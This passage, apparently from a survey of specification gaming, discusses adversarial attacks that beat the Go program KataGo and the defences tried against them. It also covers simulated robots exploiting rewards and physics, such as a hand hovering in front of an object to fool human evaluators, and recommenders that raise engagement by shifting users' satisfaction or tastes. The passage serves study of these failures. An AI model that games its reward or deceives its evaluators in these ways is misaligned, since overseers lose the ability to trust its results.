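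In Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. Suppose a program is ten points ahead near the end. One move would gain five more points and wins 98% of the time, while a quieter move gives away three points and wins 99.5% of the time. A program that maximises its probability of winning plays the quieter move. If several moves all win about 99.9% of the time, tiny errors in its estimates decide between them, and it may give up points for no visible reason. To human observers, this looks like loose endgame play. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 on a match in Seoul, describes AlphaGo as a program that played safe once it was ahead and did not try to extend its lead.

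Ignoring the margin of victory is not a failure if the goal is to win the game, because the margin doesn't affect who wins. A spectator who objects is judging the program by a human habit. It becomes a failure when the user wants something else, such as a lesson in endgame technique or an estimate of how many points a mistake lost. When a program is far behind, nearly every move has almost the same tiny chance of winning, so win probability gives it little guidance.

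A strong program starts a handicap game behind. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, estimates the expected margin in points as well as the probability of winning. In July 2026 it played Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, Shin began 18.5 points ahead on the board with a 99% chance of winning. A program that far behind can still use the estimated margin to tell better moves from worse ones. Shin avoided fights, held on to solid territory and won by 11.5 points, taking the match 2–1, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 观察者网.

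### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

A win rate is also an average over the opponents a program has played. KataGo learns by self-play, in which its opponent is a copy of itself with the same tendencies and weaknesses. If neither copy ever creates a certain kind of position, the program never learns to evaluate it, and this gap does not lower its win rate.

Researchers had reasons to expect that this would not matter. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some had also argued that cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer in games like Go as players improve. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested these expectations by training a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

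An adversary trained to beat the Go program KataGo could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary started from random play and faced a series of frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

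The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary passed too, ending the game. Under the computer ruleset used in KataGo's training, KataGo scored no points for the area containing the stray stones. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so these wins depended heavily on the ruleset. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

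The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and obtained a second adversary, whose wins do not depend on the counting rules. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

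The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

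Amateurs beat both adversaries. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the game records and used the ring strategy without a computer's help. This player won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to win. Shin, playing conventionally against a later version of KataGo, received a two-stone head start and lost one game in three.

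KataGo's high win rate came from ordinary skill, not from a trick like the one the boat used to raise its score. The error was treating results against copies of itself as evidence about all opponents. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Without further training, their adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although people have since beaten both with the ring strategy. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) provides some evidence from outside Go. Its agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched head to head but finished 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The size of this gap is uncertain because the experiment had only one run per defence.

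### The defences since 2022

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 a new network, playing without search, was winning 94.1% of games against the original adversary, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, using about half as much computing power as before. Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and it still won by capturing rings.

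*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) later tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table lists these results beside the earlier ones.

| Program attacked | Defence | KataGo-style search (visits) | Adversary's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
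| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Specially trained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New Go program | Vision transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The win rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the programs searched to different depths. More search generally helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the adversary with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 network won 27% of games when that network used 65,536 visits.

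The "gift" attack, which involves no ring, also beat that network. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then has to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Training the attack took 6% as much compute as training the network. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but worked less well against deeper search. Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another ring attack beat the May network.

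In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to withstand the adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had already trained against. The last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the defender's compute, still won 42% of games against KataGo at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate rounds and using less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made KataGo considerably harder to attack.

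The third defence changed the network's design to test whether it was to blame. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so it built up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which makes a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but a ring attack beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since playing an opponent with identical habits does little to make a program explore.

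*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that alternates the two designs. The probability of a successful attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. However, this was measured on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and a defence that resists an old attack may still fail against an adversary trained to beat it.

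In 2026 KataGo's developers also released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights. It is not yet known whether a newly trained adversary can beat them, and the earlier transformer is a reason not to assume that the design makes them robust. In August 2026 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, told livestream viewers that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). The method he described resembles the attack on KataGo, but a livestream remark is weak evidence about the newest networks.

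### Are these bugs harmless and easy to patch?

OpenAI called its boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game, and losing a game of Go doesn't injure anyone either. Some of the patches worked. Whidden changed one threshold and the Pokémon agent moved on, and the ban on early passing completely stopped the first KataGo adversary. In both cases, a programmer could state exactly what had gone wrong and write a rule against it.

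Other repairs led to new exploits. In simulated hide-and-seek, agents went on to exploit the physics after researchers enclosed the playing area. KataGo provides stronger evidence, because its developer and two research teams were trying to fix a known weakness. Between 2022 and 2024, each defence stopped or weakened the attack it was built for, but further training then produced an attack that worked. Nobody could write a simple rule against losing rings of stones, so the defenders had to supply examples and hope that the network would generalise from them. A person can teach a novice to avoid the trap, but KataGo kept failing on variants that human players see as much alike.

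Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case, since the program is far stronger than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. They still think training against a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find new attacks, which in their nine-round experiment was 18 times the amount needed to defend against them.

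Unlike ordinary opponents, the attackers could also practice without limit against a frozen copy of the program. KataGo's users had played and studied with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. For those users the program really was superhuman. Even years of ordinary play can reveal little about such a flaw. It took a program trained for the purpose to expose KataGo's trouble with rings, whereas anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see it going in circles.

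## Speed, height and grasping in simulated robots

Robotics researchers usually want a policy trained in simulation to eventually control a physical robot. When a simulated robot games its task, it therefore matters whether the flaw is in the reward or the simulator. A physical robot could also earn a badly chosen reward by falling over, but it cannot exploit errors in the simulator's physics.

### Rewards for speed, height and the look of a grasp

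In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling the joints. He scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. Some added a somersault to keep moving.

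Falling scored well because a rigid column that topples about its base moves its centre sideways by half the column's height. A 10-metre column therefore moves 5 metres, an average of 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds, and a column twice as tall scores twice as much. Both beat a creature that walks at 0.3 metres per second. In a trial of 100 seconds, the 10-metre column would average only 0.05 metres per second and the walker would win, so the length of the trial mattered as much as the choice to measure speed. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he began to reward movement.

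Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and at first scored each one by the maximum height of its centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower cannot raise. Some scores rose almost tenfold. The highest-scoring creatures were now long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. The scores alone suggested a breakthrough, and Krcah discovered what was happening only when he watched the creatures move.

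Evolution could change the bodies of these creatures, but a robot with a fixed body can find similar shortcuts. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added shaping rewards for intermediate steps, such as 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for a stack. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, assuming that only a brick in the gripper could be that high.

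In one version, the program measured this height from the wrong point on the brick. The arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, which raised its underside past the threshold. The DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of the underside. A reader asked why the arm had not then put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, which would have raised the underside further. Krakovna and colleagues replied that the reward was a fixed bonus for passing 3 centimetres, so the extra height would not have increased it.

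With another version of the reward, the arm kept holding the brick, because releasing it ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Holding a brick for 100 steps earns 25 points. The stacking reward is four times as large per step, but an agent that has never completed a stack has never received it, and the agent loses some of the grasping reward with every failed attempt.

Popov and colleagues eventually obtained policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They also found that agents could learn without the intermediate rewards if each attempt started partway through a successful run by an already trained controller. With a reward only for the finished stack, all their agents then learned the task within a million steps. Starting partway made the goal easier to reach, so no proxy was needed, but the method required a controller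 or a person that could already do the task.

A designer can also let people judge success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system in which a person watches two short video clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the robot to maximise that reward. The system learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. This backflip was more elegant than one trained on a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing.

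The same system failed at grasping. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. Dharna and colleagues point out that the evaluators saw the scene from a single perspective. They could not judge depth, so the learned reward function measured whether the hand looked right from that camera. Training favoured positions that people approved of, and hovering in front of the object is much easier than gripping it. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, though the robot did not need a model of what they might believe. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

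### What a driving reward accepts

In all these cases, someone noticed the problem by watching the robot. A reward function can also be checked on paper, before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely, usually with help from the original researchers, because only one of the ten fully described its task and reward.

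Knox and colleagues' simplest test compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Presumably everyone would rather leave the car parked. The researchers could calculate the total reward of both trips for nine of the ten publications, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip with the crash a higher total.

Suppose a reward function gives a car 1 point per kilometre of progress, subtracts C points for a crash and gives nothing for standing still. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − C points. If C is 3, it scores 2, while a parked car scores 0. The reward function correctly ranks staying parked above crashing only if C is greater than 5.

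Ranking them correctly is still a low standard, since it only rules out certain crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore also asked how often a car may crash before the reward function scores driving no higher than staying parked. If p is the probability of a successful trip, the break-even point satisfies

10p + (5 − C)(1 − p) = 0.

This gives (C − 5)/10 successful trips for every crash. Including the 5 kilometres of the failed trip, the car drives C kilometres per crash. A penalty of 100 points therefore allows a crash every 100 kilometres, and a designer who wants no more than one crash in 100,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 100,000 points, or 10,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

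None of the nine published reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the age group's rate by 37 to account for alcohol. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where the standards of public roads do not apply.

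These figures describe the reward functions, not how often the trained cars crashed. In the example with a 3-point penalty, a car that can reach its destination earns 10 points by doing so and only 2 by crashing, so it does better to avoid the crash. The weak penalty causes trouble when driving safely means giving up reward, for instance if the car could make more progress by taking risks. It also causes trouble when the car is bad at driving, because the reward function still favours setting off. In most of the eight closely studied publications that rewarded heuristics for good driving, the researchers judged their trained policies by measures other than total reward. This makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from the reward function.

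Researchers do have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash is heavily penalized, it may correctly learn that it should not drive, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the agent improves.

Progress is an obvious thing to reward in a car, as average velocity is in simulated traffic, but 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded or penalised particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The racing-game researchers noted that their cars did not take the best line through the track, partly because the reward favoured staying near the centre.

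Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes like the one with the boat in the lagoon. They suspect that trial and error had already removed them. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. This method catches a car that drives in circles, but it also fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of test roads. If the simulated car rarely gets into serious danger, a designer could easily miss a crash penalty that is thousands of times too small.

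### Physics that does not exist

A simulator calculates movement in small time steps, and the errors this introduces can give a robot energy it should not have. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, he used the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. Lehman and colleagues report that the method worked well for typical motion, but some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly.

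An object on a spring shows how this can happen. If it oscillates at ω radians per second and the simulator uses steps of Δt seconds, the basic Euler method multiplies its energy by 1 + ω²Δt² at every step, when the energy should stay the same. With steps of a hundredth of a second, an oscillation at 1 radian per second gains about 1% in energy each second, which is easy to miss. At 20 radians per second, the energy grows about fiftyfold each second. A programmer who tests the simulator on slow movements will find it accurate, but optimising for speed will favour fast movements, where the error is large.

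Later researchers ran into a related problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a handful of cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed these cells out forcefully, and the pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the calculation of the time step.

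The best-known exploits of simulated physics come from hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used the physics engine MuJoCo to train two teams in a world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders had two-fifths of the game to prepare before the seekers could move.

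The agents were not rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the playing area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

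This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box could grip it and apply this force, which moved them both. A person can't do this, because they would have to push against something other than the box, such as the floor. The hiders found a different flaw that let them push a ramp through the wall at a corner of the playing area, if they got the angle right, so that the seekers could no longer reach it.

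OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Emergent tool use*, reports that the researchers had not known their environment supported some of these strategies. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing had definitely surprised the team. The reward was not at fault, because a seeker that surfs into a shelter does find the hiders, as the designers wanted. The delay also matters, because a test that stopped after 300 million games would have found no flaws in the simulator.

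Researchers can train a neural network to imitate an environment, instead of writing a simulator by hand, and then train an agent inside the imitation. Dharna and colleagues describe this as increasingly common. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tried it with a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room and the player must stay alive. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers. They trained a second network to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They then evolved a small controller that practised only in this learned version of the game.

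In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games, and others that made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither kind of movement has this effect in Doom itself. The second network had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely produced, and the controller moved into those situations. Ha and Schmidhuber had made this easier by letting the controller read the network's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

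### A rule that nobody wrote down

In some cases, the reward and the physics work as intended, but the designer has left out a constraint that seemed too obvious to state. Simulations of two-legged walking usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, to save computing time and make learning easier. Without the cut-off, if a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the thrashing lowers the total reward that follows its good steps, so the learning algorithm undervalues them. The cut-off also implicitly requires the robot to stay upright.

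Dharna and colleagues report that Batra and other researchers removed the cut-off in 2024. The researchers' algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers had assumed that a gait in which neither foot ever touched the ground was impossible. The simulated humanoid fell over at once and learned to move on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

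An earlier experiment with a simulated six-legged robot had a similar result. It searched for the fastest gait for every combination of foot contacts, including the one in which no foot touches the ground. In that case, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Both teams were looking for variety and welcomed the surprise. The same behaviour would have been a failure for a company that wanted a humanoid to carry a tray. Its specification would have lacked a height limit, which its engineers regarded as a way of saving time.

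### Which exploits would work on a real robot?

The difference between behaviour in a simulator and behaviour in the world is called the sim-to-real gap. It arises because a simulator omits some effects, and its values for mass, friction, motor strength and delay are never exactly right. Researchers often assume that exploits of simulated physics disappear on a real robot, while the effects of a bad reward remain. The table applies this reasoning to the cases above, and its last column gives predictions from ordinary physics.

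| Behaviour in simulation | What makes it pay | On real hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Tall creature falls over | Score counts speed from the first moment | Should work |
| Arm flips the brick | Height measured from the wrong point | Should work |
| Hand hovers in front of the object | Evaluators see only one view | Should work |
| Creature swims by twitching | Errors that add energy | Should fail |
| Seeker surfs on a box | A push with nothing to push against | Should fail |
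| Humanoid slides on its hips | No rule against falling | Depends on friction and wear |

Ha and Schmidhuber measured such a transfer, although from a learned version of Doom to the original game and not to a robot. They trained a controller at each of several levels of randomness in the learned version. Scores are the average number of time steps survived, up to a maximum of 2,100.

| Randomness setting | Score in the learned game | Score in the actual game |
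|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the controller was almost perfect in the learned game but no better in the actual game than random play, which scored 210. With so little randomness, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the player did, so the controller needed no clever strategy to score well and had nothing to learn from. At a setting of 1.15, fireballs moved less predictably than in the real game, and the controller sometimes died for no visible reason. It could not rely on the model's mistakes, and it did better in the actual game than in training. Its score of 1,092 beat the previous best of 820, though results varied widely from game to game. With still more randomness, the learned game became so hard that the controller learned a more cautious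 and less successful strategy.

The learned game was a crude copy that could not even keep track of the number of monsters. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the 2026 paper on faulty simulators, gives a formula for a safe horizon that requires a far more accurate model. For a task of 2,100 steps and a tolerance of one step's reward, the formula guarantees safety only if the model's probabilities are off by less than about 1 in 4.4 million. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did well without this guarantee, but they knew that it did well only because they could test it in the actual game.

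### Closing the gap

Adding randomness to the learned game resembles domain randomisation, a standard remedy in robotics. Engineers vary the simulator's physics during training, so that each trial has a different floor, load or motor. If J(π, θ) is the total reward of a policy π in a simulator with physical parameters θ, ordinary training maximises J for a single θ, while domain randomisation maximises the average of J over a range of θ.

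Suppose a walking robot can use two gaits. A fast gait earns 10 points if the floor's coefficient of friction is within 0.02 of 0.50, and none otherwise, because the robot slips or trips. A cautious gait earns 6 points at any friction between 0.3 and 0.7. If the robot trains in a simulator with friction fixed at 0.50, it learns the fast gait and falls on a real floor with a friction of 0.45. When training draws the friction evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, the fast gait works in only a tenth of the trials and averages 1 point, so the robot learns the cautious gait, which also works on the real floor. However, the cautious gait earns 4 points fewer on any floor where the fast gait would have succeeded.

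With system identification, engineers instead fit the simulator to the real machine. They send the robot a series of commands, record how it moves, and adjust the simulator's parameters until its predictions match the recording as closely as possible. Some parameters are easy to find. If a block slides at 1 metre per second and stops after 17 centimetres, the formula μ = v²/(2gd) gives a coefficient of friction of about 0.3. In the walking example, an engineer who measured the floor's coefficient of friction as 0.45 could train a fast gait for that floor, but the gait might fail in the next room. The two methods work well together, since engineers can use measurements to choose which range of values to randomise.

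Popov and colleagues matched their simulator closely to a real arm in their laboratory. In initial experiments, they generally found good agreement between the two in performance and learning speed, although they gave no figures. Antoine Cully and colleagues, who built the six-legged robot, relied on testing instead. They evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation, and after damage the real robot tried some of them until it found one that worked, which took less than two minutes. The simulation only had to produce good candidates, because a gait that depended on a simulation error would have failed when the real robot tried it.

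Domain randomisation and system identification both adjust quantities that the simulator already contains. Varying the friction will not stop box surfing, because an agent that can push itself along in mid-air can do so at any level of friction. Baker and colleagues varied the rooms, walls and number of boxes in each game, but the agents still surfed. With less variety, the agents went through fewer stages of strategy, so randomisation seems to have helped them reach the exploits. To stop box surfing, someone had to notice the mid-air push and remove it, or the hiders had to find a defence, which they did by locking every box before they built their shelter.

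Neither method changes the reward. A tall creature falls over on both slippery and rough floors, and a hand can block a camera however strong its motors are. A more accurate simulator even makes behaviour learned from a bad reward more likely to work on the real robot. Engineers usually look for a sim-to-real gap by comparing scores in simulation and reality. This immediately exposes a policy that relies on false physics, but it misses one that exploits the reward, because the real robot earns the same high score for the same useless behaviour.

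The few hardware cases support the idea that bad rewards carry over from simulation, but they also show that real environments can be exploited in their own ways. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, without a simulator, to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory. It also relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip, so it would not transfer to another of the same type. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, its performance got worse, apparently because they had influenced it electromagnetically.

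Real conditions can also make a solution more robust if they vary enough. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the behaviour of small wheeled robots that had to find a light. Many of the robots reached it by spinning in loops, rather than by the textbook solution of steering towards it with small corrections. Spinning looked inefficient, but it was less affected by differences between individual robots, kept working at high motor speeds and was less likely to get a robot stuck in a corner.

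The clearest case of a reward flaw on hardware, described by Dharna and colleagues, is a circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved in 2002. The researchers wanted an oscillator that produced a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, and they deliberately left out the capacitors that would normally set its rhythm. To give evolution a starting point, they rewarded any output, even noise, with further credit for the right frequency and for stability. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Instead of generating its own oscillation, it used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were stable enough to score well over the two-thousandths of a second that the scoring program sampled.

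## Clicks and engagement with simulated users

Researchers who simulate a recommender system must write the reader's behaviour themselves or fit it to past records. Engineers can check a robot simulator against the laws of physics, but no comparable laws describe how a reader responds to a news feed.

### How a recommender simulation works

*RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu et al., 2019) describes a Google toolkit for simulating how users interact with a recommender system. A RecSim environment contains users with hidden features, such as interests or satisfaction, and items with features such as topic and quality. In each round, the recommender receives candidate items and any user information the designer makes available, then returns a short list, or slate. A choice model picks an item from the slate, with probabilities that depend on the user's hidden state and on what the user can tell about each item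 before clicking. The user may discover an item's quality only after clicking. A transition rule then updates the user's state, for instance by strengthening an interest or lowering satisfaction. The recommender observes the click or the viewing time, which usually also determines its reward, and adjusts its policy.

Records of past clicks cannot replace such a simulation, because they show how people responded to an earlier system's choices, not how they would have responded to different ones. In *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2021), Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, most of whom work at the advertising company Criteo, add that the scores researchers usually compute from such records are proxies that correlate poorly with results on live users. They say practitioners sometimes choose a system whose recommendations look sensible over the one with the best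 score. The researchers would rather measure reward in a simulation, though they concede that it is likely to differ from the real world.

RecSim's developers do not aim for realism. Ie and colleagues do not expect anyone to deploy a policy learned in it, and Mladenov and Hsu (2019), in Google's announcement, *RecSim*, recommend modelling only the aspect of behaviour under study. The original toolkit simulates each user separately, so what happens to one does not affect another. Google Research's *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* presents a successor that can simulate many interacting participants, which is intended to help assess long-term effects on satisfaction, fairness and safety.

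### Chocolate and kale

One RecSim environment has tempting items and wholesome ones, nicknamed "chocolate" and "kale". Chocolate gets more engagement immediately but gradually lowers the user's satisfaction, while kale gets less engagement and raises satisfaction. The idea comes from *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019).

In the simplest version, the simulator keeps a running total p for each user. At every step it multiplies the total by a number β below 1, because users gradually forget, and then adds 1 for kale or subtracts 1 for chocolate. Satisfaction is s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp)), which lies between 0 and 1, and τ sets how strongly it responds to p. Expected engagement is s multiplied by a constant that is larger for chocolate than for kale.

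Suppose β is 0.9, τ is 0.1, and the constants are 10 for chocolate and 6 for kale. These figures are invented. The table compares a feed that shows only chocolate with one that shows only kale, for a user whose p starts at 0.

| Item shown | Satisfaction, chocolate only | Engagement, chocolate only | Satisfaction, kale only | Engagement, kale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
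| 8th | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.63 | 3.8 |
| 20th | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.70 | 4.2 |
| Long run | 0.27 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 4.4 |

At any given level of satisfaction, chocolate gets more engagement than kale, so a myopic recommender never shows kale. The chocolate feed's engagement per item falls behind from the eighth item, and its total engagement falls behind from the eighteenth. In a trial that ended after a dozen items, the chocolate feed would still have had the higher total.

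A recommender that maximises total engagement over a long period will show some kale. Mladenov and colleagues calculated that kale is the better choice when satisfaction is low, and chocolate is better above a certain level. Because the recommender is rewarded only for engagement, it raises satisfaction with kale and then lowers it by showing chocolate. The user does better than with the myopic feed, but not as well as with a recommender rewarded directly for satisfaction.

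RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019) is a tutorial for building a version in which users also choose from a slate. A user in this version is about 2.7 times as likely to click on pure chocolate as on pure kale, regardless of how satisfied the user is.

Even a long-horizon recommender may fail to learn that kale is valuable, because a single item barely changes satisfaction. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that in real systems the effects can build up over 10,000 to 100,000 recommendations. When they added noise to the satisfaction signal, a standard learning algorithm could hardly tell the two kinds of item apart except when satisfaction was very high. They got better results by making the recommender repeat the same kind of item several times in a row, which made the effects of each choice larger and easier to detect. Ie and colleagues report that with this change, the learned policies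 were almost as good as if satisfaction had been fully visible.

### Changing the users, or changing who stays

Chocolate and kale change how satisfied users are, but not what they like or whether they come back. A recommender can also improve its score by changing users' tastes or which users return. Suppose a feed has 500 partisan readers, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 500 readers with mixed tastes, for whom it is right 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If the mixed readers get annoyed and leave, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the feed has lost half its audience and predicts the remaining readers' clicks no better than before. Accuracy also rises to 90% if the mixed readers stay and become partisans.

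*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as any change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and doing so changes its own data. The designers of the news feed, by contrast, wanted better predictions about their existing readers.

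A myopic system should not learn to shift its users, since doing so improves only later results. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a learning system behaves as if the incentive did not exist. They built two very small tests of whether changing the training method, but not the reward, could reveal a hidden incentive.

In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, and its loss is the squared error. Ignoring any effect on later rounds, the best prediction is 0 for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly 0 in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected loss and removes the other number's variance from the next round. A program that minimises only its current loss gains nothing from doing this.

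The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperation is usually the admirable choice, but here it represents influencing the future against the designer's wishes.

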